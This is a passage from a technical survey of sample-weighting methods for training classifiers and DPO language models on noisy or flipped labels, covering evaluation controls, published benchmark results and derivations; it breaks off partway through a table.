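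A second bias favours models that resemble the detector's own classifier. If validation keeps only the examples whose labels match that classifier's predictions, the classifier scores 100%. Using a different detector for validation helps only if it makes different mistakes, but many detectors share the mistake of treating hard examples as mislabelled.

It is safer to have people check some validation labels without seeing the detector's score. A random sample is simplest. If low scores are rare, checking a larger share of them gives a better estimate of accuracy on the examples that weighting affects most, but the overall accuracy then needs a correction. For example, suppose 18% of the photographs are in the low-score band, but half of the 600 checked photographs come from it. Accuracy on those 300 should count for 18% of the total, and accuracy on the other 300 for 82%. This correction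 depends only on how the examples were sampled, so it holds even if the detector is wrong.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Weighted training changes more than the influence of wrong labels. It can also change the learning rate, the class balance and the amount of tuning. Four comparison runs help to separate these effects:

- Unweighted training with the same number of steps and the same average weight.
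- Shuffled weights, where the experimenter assigns the same set of weights to examples at random. The average weight and the ESS stay the same, but the expected corrupted share returns to the corruption rate. If this run does as well as the weighted one, the detector is not the reason for the gain. Shuffling only within each class also preserves the class totals, so it shows how much of the gain came from class balance.
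- A tuned filter that uses the same detector and the best threshold. If graded weights don't beat it, the extra work of calibration has brought no benefit.
- Known-corruption weights, which are 0 for corrupted examples and 1 for clean ones, or 1/(1 − ρ) for clean examples if the flip rate ρ differs between classes. This run requires data where the errors are known.

If the weights change during training, the shuffled run needs either a record of the weights from the weighted run or a fresh shuffle within each batch.

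The known-corruption run, which trains only on clean examples, provides a reference for judging the size of a filter's gains. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels, for example, the filter of Pleiss and colleagues achieved 95% of that run's reduction in error. This share can exceed 100%, as it did on CIFAR-100, and it means little when the run itself reduces error only slightly. George and colleagues also trained on all examples with corrected labels, which shows how much a perfect filter loses by discarding inputs.

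Every method should get the same tuning budget. In their filtering experiments, George and colleagues combined 12 detector settings, 12 classifier settings and ten thresholds, giving 1,440 versions of each pipeline. Unfiltered training has no detector settings or thresholds to vary, so the extra trials should go to its learning rate, regularisation and training length. Heavier regularisation is a strong alternative to filtering, and George and colleagues found that the best classifiers on unfiltered data usually needed more of it.

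The final test set should not be used for tuning. If ten equally good models have independent sampling errors of 0.7 points, the one that scores highest will appear, on average, about 1.1 points better than it is. Papers on noisy labels often report the highest test accuracy over all epochs, which has the same bias. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that figure along with the average test accuracy over the last epochs and the test accuracy at the epoch with the best validation accuracy on noisy labels. Only the last figure reflects a choice that a developer without clean labels could make.

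Repeated runs show whether a gain exceeds the variation between random seeds. If results have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.41 points with three seeds each and 0.22 with ten. For artificial noise, each seed should also produce a new set of wrong labels; otherwise the runs measure performance on only one pattern of errors.

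A comparison should also cover at least uniform, class-dependent and real label errors. George and colleagues found no clear correlation between how well a filtering method did under uniform noise and how well it did under noise from labelling rules on the same datasets. A run on data without known errors is also useful, because it shows any accuracy lost by weighting clean examples.

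## Training experiments: classifiers with corrupted labels

A detector that ranks examples well can still lead to a poor classifier, so weights have to be tested by training networks with them. Older experiments use a fixed formula to turn each example's loss into a weight. In newer ones, the formula has parameters that change during training, often with the help of a small trusted set of examples whose labels someone has checked.

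### Fixed rules based on the loss

In Kumar and Amid's experiments with constrained reweighting, each example in a batch got a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/λ), where ℓ is its current loss and λ controls how unequal the weights can become. The method has no separate cap or floor on the weights. It normalises them in every batch, so the learning rate doesn't change.

Majidi, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Exponentiated Gradient Reweighting for Robust Training Under Label Noise and Beyond*, store a weight for every training example. It starts at 1, and each time the example appears in a batch it changes to

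w ← (w × exp(−ηℓ))^r,

where η sets the speed of the weight updates and r is slightly below 1. Repeated substitution gives ln w = −η × (rℓ₁ + r²ℓ₂ + r³ℓ₃ + …), where ℓ₁ is the latest loss, ℓ₂ the one before, and so on. Both methods therefore use an exponential map, but this one applies it to a sum of past losses in which recent losses count most. A wrong label that the network memorises late in training keeps a low weight for some time, because its earlier losses were high.

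The exponent r lets the weights of hard but correctly labelled examples recover. With r = 0.98, a weight that has dropped to 0.1 climbs back to about 0.32 after 34 visits if the loss falls to zero. With r = 1, it would never recover. Majidi and colleagues saw such recoveries on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with 40% of the labels flipped uniformly. They increased η over the first 20 passes through the data and then reduced it, because losses early in training are a poor guide to which labels are wrong.

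Kumar and Amid compared both rules on CIFAR-10, using the same network and tuning every method on 5,000 validation images with the same kind of label noise. They also tested mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels and uses no detector score. The table gives percent accuracy on clean test labels.

| Label noise | Ordinary training | Constrained weights | Exponentiated-gradient weights | Mixup |
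|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 93.7 |
| Uniform, 20% | 84.0 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| Uniform, 40% | 78.6 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 85.0 |
| Uniform, 60% | 67.6 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 75.1 |
| Uniform, 80% | 36.9 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 44.4 |
| Class-dependent, 40% | 76.7 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 88.1 |

Both rules gave higher accuracy than ordinary training at every noise level and lowered accuracy on clean data by at most 0.3 points. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, where constrained weights raised accuracy from 43.3% to 60.5% with 40% uniform noise and from 45.8% to 62.4% with 40% class-dependent noise.

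Mixup did about as well as the weighting rules on CIFAR-10, except at 60% noise, where both rules were clearly better. A method that doesn't try to find the wrong labels can therefore achieve much of the same gain by making them harder to memorise. The experiment had no run with shuffled weights, so it can't show how much of the benefit of weighting came from identifying the right examples. Kumar and Amid got their best results under uniform noise by combining the weights with mixup, reaching 90.0% at 40% noise. That version also changed the labels, so the gain isn't due to the weights alone.

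Majidi and colleagues tested their rule on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. A ResNet-18 trained the ordinary way reached 72.6% accuracy with clean labels and 65.4% with 40% of the labels flipped. Exponentiated-gradient weights raised accuracy with the flipped labels to 67.4%, recovering 29% of the loss. A competing method that learns a weight for each example by gradient descent reached 67.2%, and a noise-robust loss without weights reached 66.2%.

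### Corruption that the loss does not reveal

An example's content can also be corrupted while its label remains correct. Majidi and colleagues blurred 40% of the Fashion-MNIST training images without changing any labels. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 89.1%, but the blurred and sharp images had about the same average loss throughout training, so the loss provided almost no information for weighting them.

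They therefore replaced the loss in the weight update with a measure of sharpness based on the Laplacian operator, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness. The operator's output varies less across a blurred image than across a sharp one, so using the negative of its variance gave sharper images larger weights. Accuracy rose to 90.1%, recovering a little under half of the lost accuracy. The formula was otherwise unchanged except that r was set to 1, so the improvement came from using a detector suited to the corruption.

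The gains were much smaller on ImageNet, where a separate neural network rated the visual quality of each photograph. Weighting raised accuracy from 70.9% to 71.1% when the training images had compression artefacts and from 71.0% to 71.2% when they were blurred. The competing method, which relies on the training loss, did worse than ordinary training in both cases. Even a suitable detector could not have raised accuracy much, because the corruption had lowered it by less than two points.

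### Learning the map from a trusted set

A fixed rule assumes that a high loss means a wrong label. MW-Net, short for Meta-Weight-Net, learns the relationship instead. Its small weighting network turns each loss into a weight between 0 and 1, and each training step has two levels:

1. The classifier takes a tentative step on a batch of training examples, using the current weights.
2. The method measures the tentative classifier's loss on the trusted set and adjusts the weighting network to reduce that loss.
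3. The classifier returns to its previous state and takes the real step, using weights from the adjusted network.

The second step depends on whether a training example pulls the classifier in the same direction as the trusted set. Let g be the gradient of the training example's loss and g* the average gradient on the trusted set. For a small learning rate η, adding 1 to the example's weight changes the trusted loss by approximately

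−η × (g · g*).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and a larger weight reduces the trusted loss. The gradient from a bird labelled "dog" tends to oppose the gradient from the trusted birds, so a smaller weight is better. But MW-Net cannot weight each example separately, because its weighting network takes only the loss as input. At each loss value, it learns from how well the gradients of all examples with that loss agree, on average, with the trusted gradient.

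The trusted set is the main cost. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting Under Label Noise?*, argue that noisy examples can take its place if the second step uses a robust loss such as the mean absolute error. For a classifier that gives the label a probability p, this loss is proportional to 1 − p. Over all K possible labels, the values of 1 − p add up to K − 1, whatever the classifier predicts. If labels flip uniformly at a rate ρ, the expected loss on the noisy label is therefore

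ρ + (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) × (1 − p),

where p is now the probability of the true label. With ten classes and 40% noise, this is 0.4 + 0.56 × (1 − p). The constant doesn't affect the gradient, and the factor of 0.56 shrinks it without changing its expected direction. Noisy examples thus give the same signal as clean ones, only weaker, so the method needs more of them. Cross-entropy doesn't have this property because its sum over all labels depends on the predictions.

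Ghosh and Lan report that this version of MW-Net beat other methods that used no clean examples and performed about as well as methods that did use them. The calculation above applies to uniform noise. If one class is often mislabeled as another, the expected gradient can change direction as well as size, so success under uniform noise doesn't settle whether real label errors require a trusted set.

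### How learned weights change during training

Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analyse a simpler method that gives each example its own adjustable weight. It makes the same kind of tentative step as MW-Net and then limits every weight to between 0 and 1. They study two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a very wide network whose output starts at zero. At each step, an example's weight moves in proportion to a sum over the trusted examples of

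(training residual) × (similarity) × (trusted residual).

A residual is the network's output minus the label. The similarity measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other.

Suppose dogs have the label +1 and birds −1. A bird photograph mislabelled "dog" starts with a residual of −1, while a trusted bird has a residual of +1. If their similarity is 0.5, the product is −0.5 and the weight falls. With the correct label, the photograph would have a residual of +1, so the product would be 0.5 and the weight would rise.

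Zhang and colleagues prove that training then goes through three phases, with high probability over the random starting parameters:

- In the first phase, the weights of clean examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0.
- In the second, the weights stay there while the network fits the trusted set.
- In the third, the trusted residuals are close to zero, so they no longer reliably separate the two groups, and mislabelled examples can regain weight.

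In the bird example, the output for the mislabelled photograph may have moved to −1 by the end of the second phase, giving a training residual of −2. If the trusted residual has fallen to 0.01, the product is only −0.02. Approximation errors of that size can determine whether the weight rises or falls. Zhang and colleagues saw the three phases on a two-class version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Late in training, the weights of mislabelled examples slowly drifted slightly above zero.

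The bounds of 0 and 1 contribute to this failure because a weight at zero keeps no record of how strongly earlier steps pushed it down, so even a small wrong step can make it positive. A method could instead store an unbounded running total and apply the bounds only when it uses the weight. A mislabelled example would then regain influence only if late errors outweighed all the earlier evidence. The theorem does not cover this variant.

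The guarantee also depends on a strong assumption about the data. In its simplest form, the assumption is that every pair of inputs from the same class has positive similarity and every pair from different classes has negative similarity. A single trusted example would then be enough to classify every input correctly, because inputs with positive similarity to it belong to its class and all others belong to the other class. Zhang and colleagues relax the assumption by allowing the similarities to be shifted by a constant, but the classes must still be separable in this way. The theorem explains how the weights separate clean from mislabelled examples in an easy problem. It does not show that weighting is better than learning from the trusted set alone.

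### Early stopping and learned weights

Zhang and colleagues compared MW-Net's accuracy after the last pass through the data and after its best pass. The table shows both, along with results for ordinary training and for their own method, feature-based reweighting. All figures are percent accuracy on clean test labels.

| Data and noise | Ordinary training | MW-Net, last | MW-Net, best | Feature-based |
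|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform 20% | 87.0 | 85.8 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 50% | 78.2 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent 40% | 85.0 | 77.8 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 20% | 58.7 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 50% | 42.5 | 46.5 | 58.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent 40% | 42.7 | 45.3 | 53.4 | 73.2 |

Stopping MW-Net at its best pass added between 4.5 and 11.7 points. Without early stopping, it did worse than ordinary training in all three CIFAR-10 settings. The comparison doesn't include the best pass for ordinary training, so we cannot tell how much of MW-Net's higher figure comes from the weights and how much from stopping early. The best-pass figures probably also have the selection bias described in the previous section.

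Feature-based reweighting avoids the two-level update and the fading signal. It compares each training example's features in the network's second-to-last layer with those of the trusted examples, and raises the example's weight when it resembles trusted examples with the same label. The comparison doesn't use the trusted residuals, so it still works after the network has fitted the trusted set. It also takes less compute, since each step needs only a table of similarities.

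The method used 2,000 trusted images, but most baselines in the paper's main comparison did not, including the strongest one on CIFAR-100 with class-dependent noise, which reached 61.7%. Trusted labels are especially informative in that setting, where 40% of each class carries the label of a related class. A fairer comparison would add the 2,000 images to the baselines' training data or use them to fine-tune the baselines after training.

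### Do weights matter once a network fits all its data?

The late failure in the three-phase analysis happens because the weights become wrong. Correct weights also have a problem, because a network with enough parameters can fit every example, however little weight the example has.

A toy model with one adjustable parameter per example shows the mechanism. Each parameter starts at zero and should reach a target of 1. Gradient descent on a squared loss closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap at each step. With a learning rate of 0.05, the gap for an example with weight w is (1 − 0.05w)^t after t steps. The table shows how much of the target the model has fitted. The last column gives the result when a penalty on large parameters, with a strength of 0.1, is added and training continues until the parameters stop changing.

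| Weight | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Final fit with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 39% | 9% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Giving a wrong label a weight of 0.1 only delays its memorisation by a factor of ten. The same is true for any linear model with more parameters than examples, as long as the inputs are linearly independent and training starts from zero. Gradient descent then moves the parameters only along combinations of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits all the labels. Every set of positive sample weights therefore leads to the same final model, though by a different path.

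Unlike a positive weight, a weight of zero removes the example from training. A model that trains until it fits everything will eventually fit a wrong label if a floor keeps its weight above zero, but a filter can keep that label out permanently. Graded weights therefore need something to stop the model from fitting every example exactly. Early stopping does this by limiting the number of steps, and a penalty does it by making the final fit depend on the weights.

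Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested sample weights on real networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* The weights affected the networks early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. A penalty on large parameters restored some of it, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They point out that the strength of the penalty determines how much the sample weights matter, so a correct weight no longer has a predictable effect.

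Later work disagrees about how general the problem is. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2022 analysis by Zhai and co-authors found that many weighting schemes may offer no improvement over ordinary training in over-parameterised networks. That analysis assumes that every weight settles at a positive value, so it doesn't apply to weights that reach zero. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) attributes the problem to the loss function. Cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as a network becomes more confident, and the paper shows that losses that shrink more slowly can restore the effect of the weights.

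These two papers and Byrd and Lipton's mostly concern importance weights for a changed mix of inputs or classes, where all the labels can be right and fitting them exactly is harmless. Memorising wrong labels, however, is itself harmful. A low weight can still help if training stops before the network memorises the suspect labels, as it could in the MW-Net comparison, but it helps much less in a long run without regularisation.

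### LiLAW: a map with three parameters

Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, replace the weighting network with a formula that has only three learned parameters. Let p be the classifier's probability for the given label and m its highest probability for any label. The weight is

σ(αp − m) + σ(m − βp) + exp(−(δp − m)²/2),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The parameters start at α = 10, β = 2 and δ = 6. The three terms are meant to represent easy, hard and moderately difficult examples. Each term is at most 1, so the weight cannot exceed 3, and no separate cap or floor is needed.

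With two classes and the starting parameters, the formula gives the weights in the second column.

| Probability of the given label | Weight | Gradient relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| 0.60 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| 0.40 | 1.62 | 2.68 |
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.05 |

The weight increases as the label becomes less plausible, whereas a monotone map would decrease it. However, the published algorithm doesn't hold the weight fixed when it computes the gradient, so the classifier can also reduce its loss by changing the weight. When this effect is included, as in the last column, labels with a probability of 0.40 have by far the largest relative gradient, and the most suspect label has the smallest. LiLAW therefore emphasises doubtful examples more than it suppresses implausible ones, at least at the start.

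After each training batch, LiLAW adjusts α, β and δ to reduce the weighted loss on a validation batch. Unlike MW-Net, it keeps the classifier fixed during this step, so it does not test whether training with the new weights would improve the classifier. The easiest way to reduce a weighted loss is to reduce the weights. Moturu and colleagues show that α therefore always falls and β always rises, whatever the validation labels are. The labels affect only the speed of these changes and the direction of δ. This would explain why clean validation labels did not help on CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, where LiLAW added 1.29 points with clean labels and 1.35 with noisy ones.

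The paper also proves that LiLAW can separate clean from noisy labels if examples of each class get their correct label more often than any other single label, and more often than examples of any other class get that label. Under this condition, the first term of the weight is larger for clean examples than for mislabelled ones with the same label, but the second term is smaller. The proof doesn't show that the weight, which is the sum of the two terms, is larger for clean examples.

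The CIFAR-100 experiments used a large image classifier pretrained on 21,000 categories of photographs, and trained it for ten passes. With 50% uniform noise, the results over five random seeds were:

- 46.3% when training adjusted the whole network without LiLAW, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points
- 75.0% when training adjusted only the last two layers without LiLAW, with a standard deviation of 0.4
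- 75.7% when training adjusted only the last two layers with LiLAW, with a standard deviation of 1.0

Freezing most of the network gained 29 points, and the weights added another 0.7. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the 0.7-point gain is about 0.5 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Moturu and colleagues conclude that LiLAW is more effective than pruning because it reached 76.6% in a single run, versus 74.3% for training only on the clean half of the data. But training the last two layers without LiLAW reached 75.2%, so that comparison doesn't show a benefit from the weights either. The single-run gains were larger at higher noise levels, up to 3.2 points at 80% noise.

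LiLAW looks more useful where training adjusted the whole network. With 50% noise, it improved accuracy on all ten medical image datasets tested, by a median of 2.4 points. The gains ranged from 0.4 points on blood cells to 20.4 on kidney tissue, where accuracy rose from 31.8% to 52.2%. The paper doesn't report the variation between seeds for these tests. Repeated runs would be particularly informative for kidney tissue, because the large gain came from a run in which ordinary training had done very badly.

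The stated noise level may also be misleading. Two of the medical datasets have only two classes, so flipping half of the labels at random would leave nothing to learn. Yet ordinary training reached 84% on one of them, chest X-rays for pneumonia. The stated "50%" probably means that half the labels were redrawn at random, which leaves about half of those unchanged. Kumar and Amid warn that papers differ in this definition. With ten classes, redrawing 40% of the labels makes only 36% of all labels wrong.

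### Injected and natural errors

All these methods made their clearest gains on label errors that researchers had injected. Clothing1M, a dataset of roughly one million web-labelled photographs, contains natural errors instead. Three of the papers report results on it, all with a pretrained ResNet-50.

| Study | Ordinary training | Weighted training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Amid, constrained weights | 70.3% | 70.5% | 0.2 |
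| Moturu and colleagues, LiLAW | 69.2% | 71.4% | 2.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, feature-based | 68.9% | 74.2% | 5.2 |

The baselines differ by 1.4 points, which is more than some of the gains. Kumar and Amid tuned the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters for ordinary training and got a better baseline than earlier papers had reported. None of the methods they tried improved on it significantly. Exponentiated-gradient weights also reached 70.5%, and a version of constrained reweighting that also adjusts the labels reached 70.8%. Moturu and colleagues took their baseline from earlier publications. LiLAW's advantage would be about half as large against the tuned baseline, although the training set-ups may differ.

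Zhang and colleagues report the largest gain, but their use of 2,000 checked images may explain part of it. Their method and baseline were both trained on 120,000 photographs selected to balance the noisy class labels, so this selection doesn't explain the gain.

CIFAR-N, the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for the CIFAR images, allows a closer comparison because the artificial tests used the same images. With the worst human labels for CIFAR-10, feature-based reweighting reached 85.6% and the best competing method 83.8%. With majority-vote labels, the figures were 92.3% and 91.4%, and on CIFAR-100 with human labels, they were 64.7% and 61.2%. These leads are smaller than the 11.5-point lead on CIFAR-100 with injected class-dependent errors. They are still encouraging, but again only the new method used the 2,000 checked images to set its weights.

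The gains on Clothing1M are probably smaller partly because detection is weaker there. In the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, the loss missed far more errors on Clothing1M than under uniform noise on CIFAR-10. There may also be less memorisation to prevent on Clothing1M, because the network is pretrained and training is short (only ten passes in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues). Existing results don't separate these explanations. Separating them would require varying the kind of error while keeping the images, the starting network and the length of training the same.

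### Separate tests of caps and calibration

None of these classifier experiments isolates the effect of a cap. Majidi and colleagues come closest, but they tested principal component analysis, which summarises images with a small number of patterns, rather than a classifier. They used two sets of face photographs corrupted by random noise, blocked-out areas or blur, and measured the error in reconstructing clean test images, averaged over 50 runs.

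| Images and corruption | No weights | Weights | Weights with a cap | Weights with r below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, random noise | 37.5 | 28.5 | 28.4 | 25.9 |
| AT&T, blocked areas | 23.1 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| UMIST, random noise | 100.5 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 73.8 |
| UMIST, blocked areas | 65.3 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 58.4 |

The cap made almost no difference. The exponent r, which makes all weights more equal, reduced the error by 7% to 9% under random noise. With blur, the methods gave similar results. The cap may have made little difference because it rarely took effect, so the experiment doesn't show that caps are useless. It is also weak evidence about neural networks, which can memorise individual examples, unlike a model limited to a small number of shared patterns.

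The evidence on calibration is just as limited. Moturu and colleagues ran LiLAW with and without temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's outputs by a constant to correct overconfidence. With 50% noise on CIFAR-100, LiLAW added 1.32 points with scaling and 1.35 without. This tests a one-parameter correction of the classifier, and the resulting weights were not probabilities that an example was clean. No classifier in these papers was trained with weights from a detector whose scores had been calibrated into likelihood ratios.

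A direct test would need only four weighted runs with the same detector, using raw or calibrated scores, each with and without a cap. The runs would have to use the same map from scores to weights, the same average weight and the same stopping rule. Reporting the effective sample size and the share of weight above the cap would show whether the cap could have affected the results. Reporting the detector's calibration loss would show whether calibration could have affected them.

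## Training experiments: noisy preference data for language models

Developers also train language models on judgements of which of two responses is better. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response a rater preferred, so a wrong label is a flipped preference. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on such pairs. For responses A and B, it computes the margin

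u = β × [ln(P(A)/P₀(A)) − ln(P(B)/P₀(B))],

where P is a response's probability under the model in training, P₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a small constant. The predicted probability that A is better is σ(u), where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss is −ln σ(u) if the label favours A and −ln σ(−u) if it favours B. With β = 0.1, raising the log-probability of A by 12 and lowering that of B by 10 gives u = 2.2, or a 0.90 probability that A is better.

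### How flips shift the log-odds

Raters disagree, so even correctly recorded labels are split. Let η be the share of raters who prefer A, and π the share of noisy labels that favour A. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, π = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η). DPO's expected loss is smallest when σ(u) = π, so the model learns the log-odds ln(π/(1 − π)) instead of ln(η/(1 − η)). If 90% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels flip, 74% of labels favour A, and the learned log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05.

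Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive weights that cancel this shift. Let g_A be the weight of the pair when its label favours A, and g_B its weight when the label favours B. The expected loss is then

−π g_A ln σ(u) − (1 − π) g_B ln σ(−u).

Setting the derivative to zero gives π g_A (1 − σ(u)) = (1 − π) g_B σ(u). Since σ(u)/(1 − σ(u)) is e^u, the learned margin is

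u = ln(π/(1 − π)) + ln(g_A/g_B),

and it matches the true log-odds when

g_A/g_B = [η/(1 − η)] × [(1 − π)/π].

The table shows the shift and the required ratio for η = 0.9.

| Flip rate | Labels favouring A | Learned log-odds without weights | Weight ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 6.5 |

Only the ratio of the weights matters in this calculation, so both can be as small as we like. One solution is g_A = kη/π and g_B = k(1 − η)/(1 − π), which are the importance weights from the derivation section times a constant k. Neither importance weight can exceed 1/(1 − ε), so g_A and g_B stay below 1 if k is less than 1 − ε. Any number between 0 and 1 is the sigmoid of some number, so a sigmoid weight can satisfy the condition. With 20% flips and k = 0.75, the weights are 0.91 and 0.29.

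The simplest sigmoid weight, σ(u) for the labelled preference, doesn't satisfy the condition. At the true log-odds of 2.20, it gives weights of 0.90 and 0.10, a ratio of 9 instead of 3.2. In general, the ratio is e^u. Substituting that into the equation for the learned margin gives u = ln(π/(1 − π)) + u, which has no solution unless the labels are evenly split. The margin therefore keeps growing towards the majority label until training stops. If training treats the weight as a constant when taking the gradient, this weighting is equivalent to generalised cross-entropy with q = 1, or the mean absolute error.

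### Noise-robust versions of DPO

Several methods change DPO's loss to resist flipped labels, but only some of them weight examples. Comparing their pull, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the margin, shows which ones do. DPO's pull is 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the labelled preference, so it is largest on pairs where the model disagrees with the label. The table gives the pull for a flip rate of 20%.

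| Method | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Debiased loss (rDPO) | 1.28 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Distributionally robust (Dr. DPO), before normalising | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Importance weight computed from p | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Label smoothing, known here as conservative DPO or cDPO, mixes the loss on the given label with a share ε of the loss on the reversed one. The debiased loss subtracts the reversed loss instead and rescales the result:

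[(1 − ε) × loss on the given label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε).

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves that its loss, rDPO, equals the loss on the unflipped label when averaged over random flips. Compared with plain DPO, cDPO lowers the coefficient on every pair's gradient by the flip rate ε, while rDPO raises it by ε/(1 − 2ε). Neither method identifies which pairs are wrong, so neither is example weighting.

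The two corrections move the learned log-odds in opposite directions. In the example with η = 0.9 and 20% flips, rDPO restores the correct 2.20, but cDPO lowers the log-odds from 1.05 to 0.59, because its smoothing pulls them toward zero when the flips have already done so. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on film reviews with 40% flips, using the small model GPT-2-large. The average reward, on a scale up to 1, was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. According to their bounds, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels, which is 2.8 times at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%.

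Dr. DPO, introduced by Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, does weight examples. Its loss is −β′ ln of the average of p^(1/β′). Differentiating this gives DPO's gradient with each pair weighted by p^(1/β′), divided by the average of that quantity. Kumar and Amid used the same exponential map of the loss for classifiers. The weights favour the pairs that the model already fits best, although Wu and colleagues describe the method as optimising against the worst case. With β′ = 1, the weight is the simple sigmoid from above, normalised.

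*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also belongs with the weighting methods. It fits the likelihood of the noisy labels and lets the flip rate vary between examples, whereas cDPO uses one rate for all. For a pair with flip rate ε, the gradient of this likelihood is DPO's gradient times (1 − 2ε)p/(ε + (1 − 2ε)p), which is the importance weight in the last row of the table times a constant. Estimating ε for each pair is hard when every pair has only one label.

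### PACMR-DPO: learning the weight without a trusted set

Qu and colleagues' own method, PACMR-DPO, replaces the fixed sigmoid with a learned one, σ(a × u + b). A small neural network sets a and b for each pair using the margin u, which is the difference between two log-ratios, and the sum of those log-ratios. A flip reverses the sign of u but leaves the sum unchanged, so when flips are random, the sum alone can't reveal a flip, though it can still adjust the weight. The learned weights mostly increased with u.

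The weighting network learns through the same kind of two-level update as Meta-Weight-Net, but the outer step, which adjusts this network, needs no checked labels. A translation system rewords other training prompts by translating them from English to Chinese and back, leaving the responses unchanged. If the language model, after its tentative step, assigns a probability of at least 60% to one response being better under the original prompt, that preference becomes a provisional label. The outer step then uses the model's loss on this label under the reworded prompt instead of the loss on a trusted set.

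The method shifts the language model's parameters slightly in each direction along the gradient of the loss on the provisional labels and compares the two resulting losses on every training pair. This uses less memory than differentiating through the tentative step.

Qu and colleagues prove that an ideal two-level method would recover the same optimum as DPO on clean data, but the proof assumes that the outer step uses clean preferences. Consistency is a weaker signal than clean preferences, because a model can be consistently wrong. They checked the provisional labels with a model trained on the original data, before any artificial flips. At the 60% threshold, the labels matched the original preferences for 83% of the selected summary pairs and 76% of the selected dialogue pairs. Labels from a model trained on flipped data would probably match less often.

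### Results on summaries and dialogue

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two datasets: about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and about 152,000 pairs of chatbot replies (Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data). They flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels at random and trained each model for one pass through the data. Each model answered 800 test prompts, and GPT-5.1 compared every answer with that of a standard DPO model. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each method won.

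| Method | Summaries, 20% flips | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% flips | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 14.1 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| rDPO | 45.4 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 55.4 | 60.9 | 49.6 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 39.9 |
| Learned weights, checked labels | 52.8 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 73.4 | 39.0 |
| PACMR-DPO | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 40.6 |

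Ties are counted separately, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement over DPO. On dialogue at 40% flips, PACMR-DPO won 41% of comparisons and lost 17%. On summaries at 20% flips, it won 62% and lost 14%. Among the methods without checked labels, PACMR-DPO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, and rDPO was slightly ahead in the sixth.

The version with checked labels used the same weighting network but trained it on 256 summary pairs or 512 dialogue pairs. Three language models reviewed those labels, and the researchers reversed a label only when all three disagreed with it. This version beat PACMR-DPO in two settings and did worse in four. Most of the differences are small, so consistency seems to be a workable substitute for a few hundred labels of this quality. The comparison doesn't show what a larger set of labels checked by people would achieve.

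### Learned and fixed weights

Qu and colleagues also trained with the fixed weight σ(u) and tried three confidence thresholds for the provisional labels. The 60% row repeats the PACMR-DPO results from the table above.

| Weight | Summaries, 20% flips | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% flips | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ(u) | 55.0 | 61.5 | 49.4 | 62.6 | 63.9 | 37.5 |
| Learned, 55% threshold | 54.6 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 60.0 | 73.0 | 36.9 |
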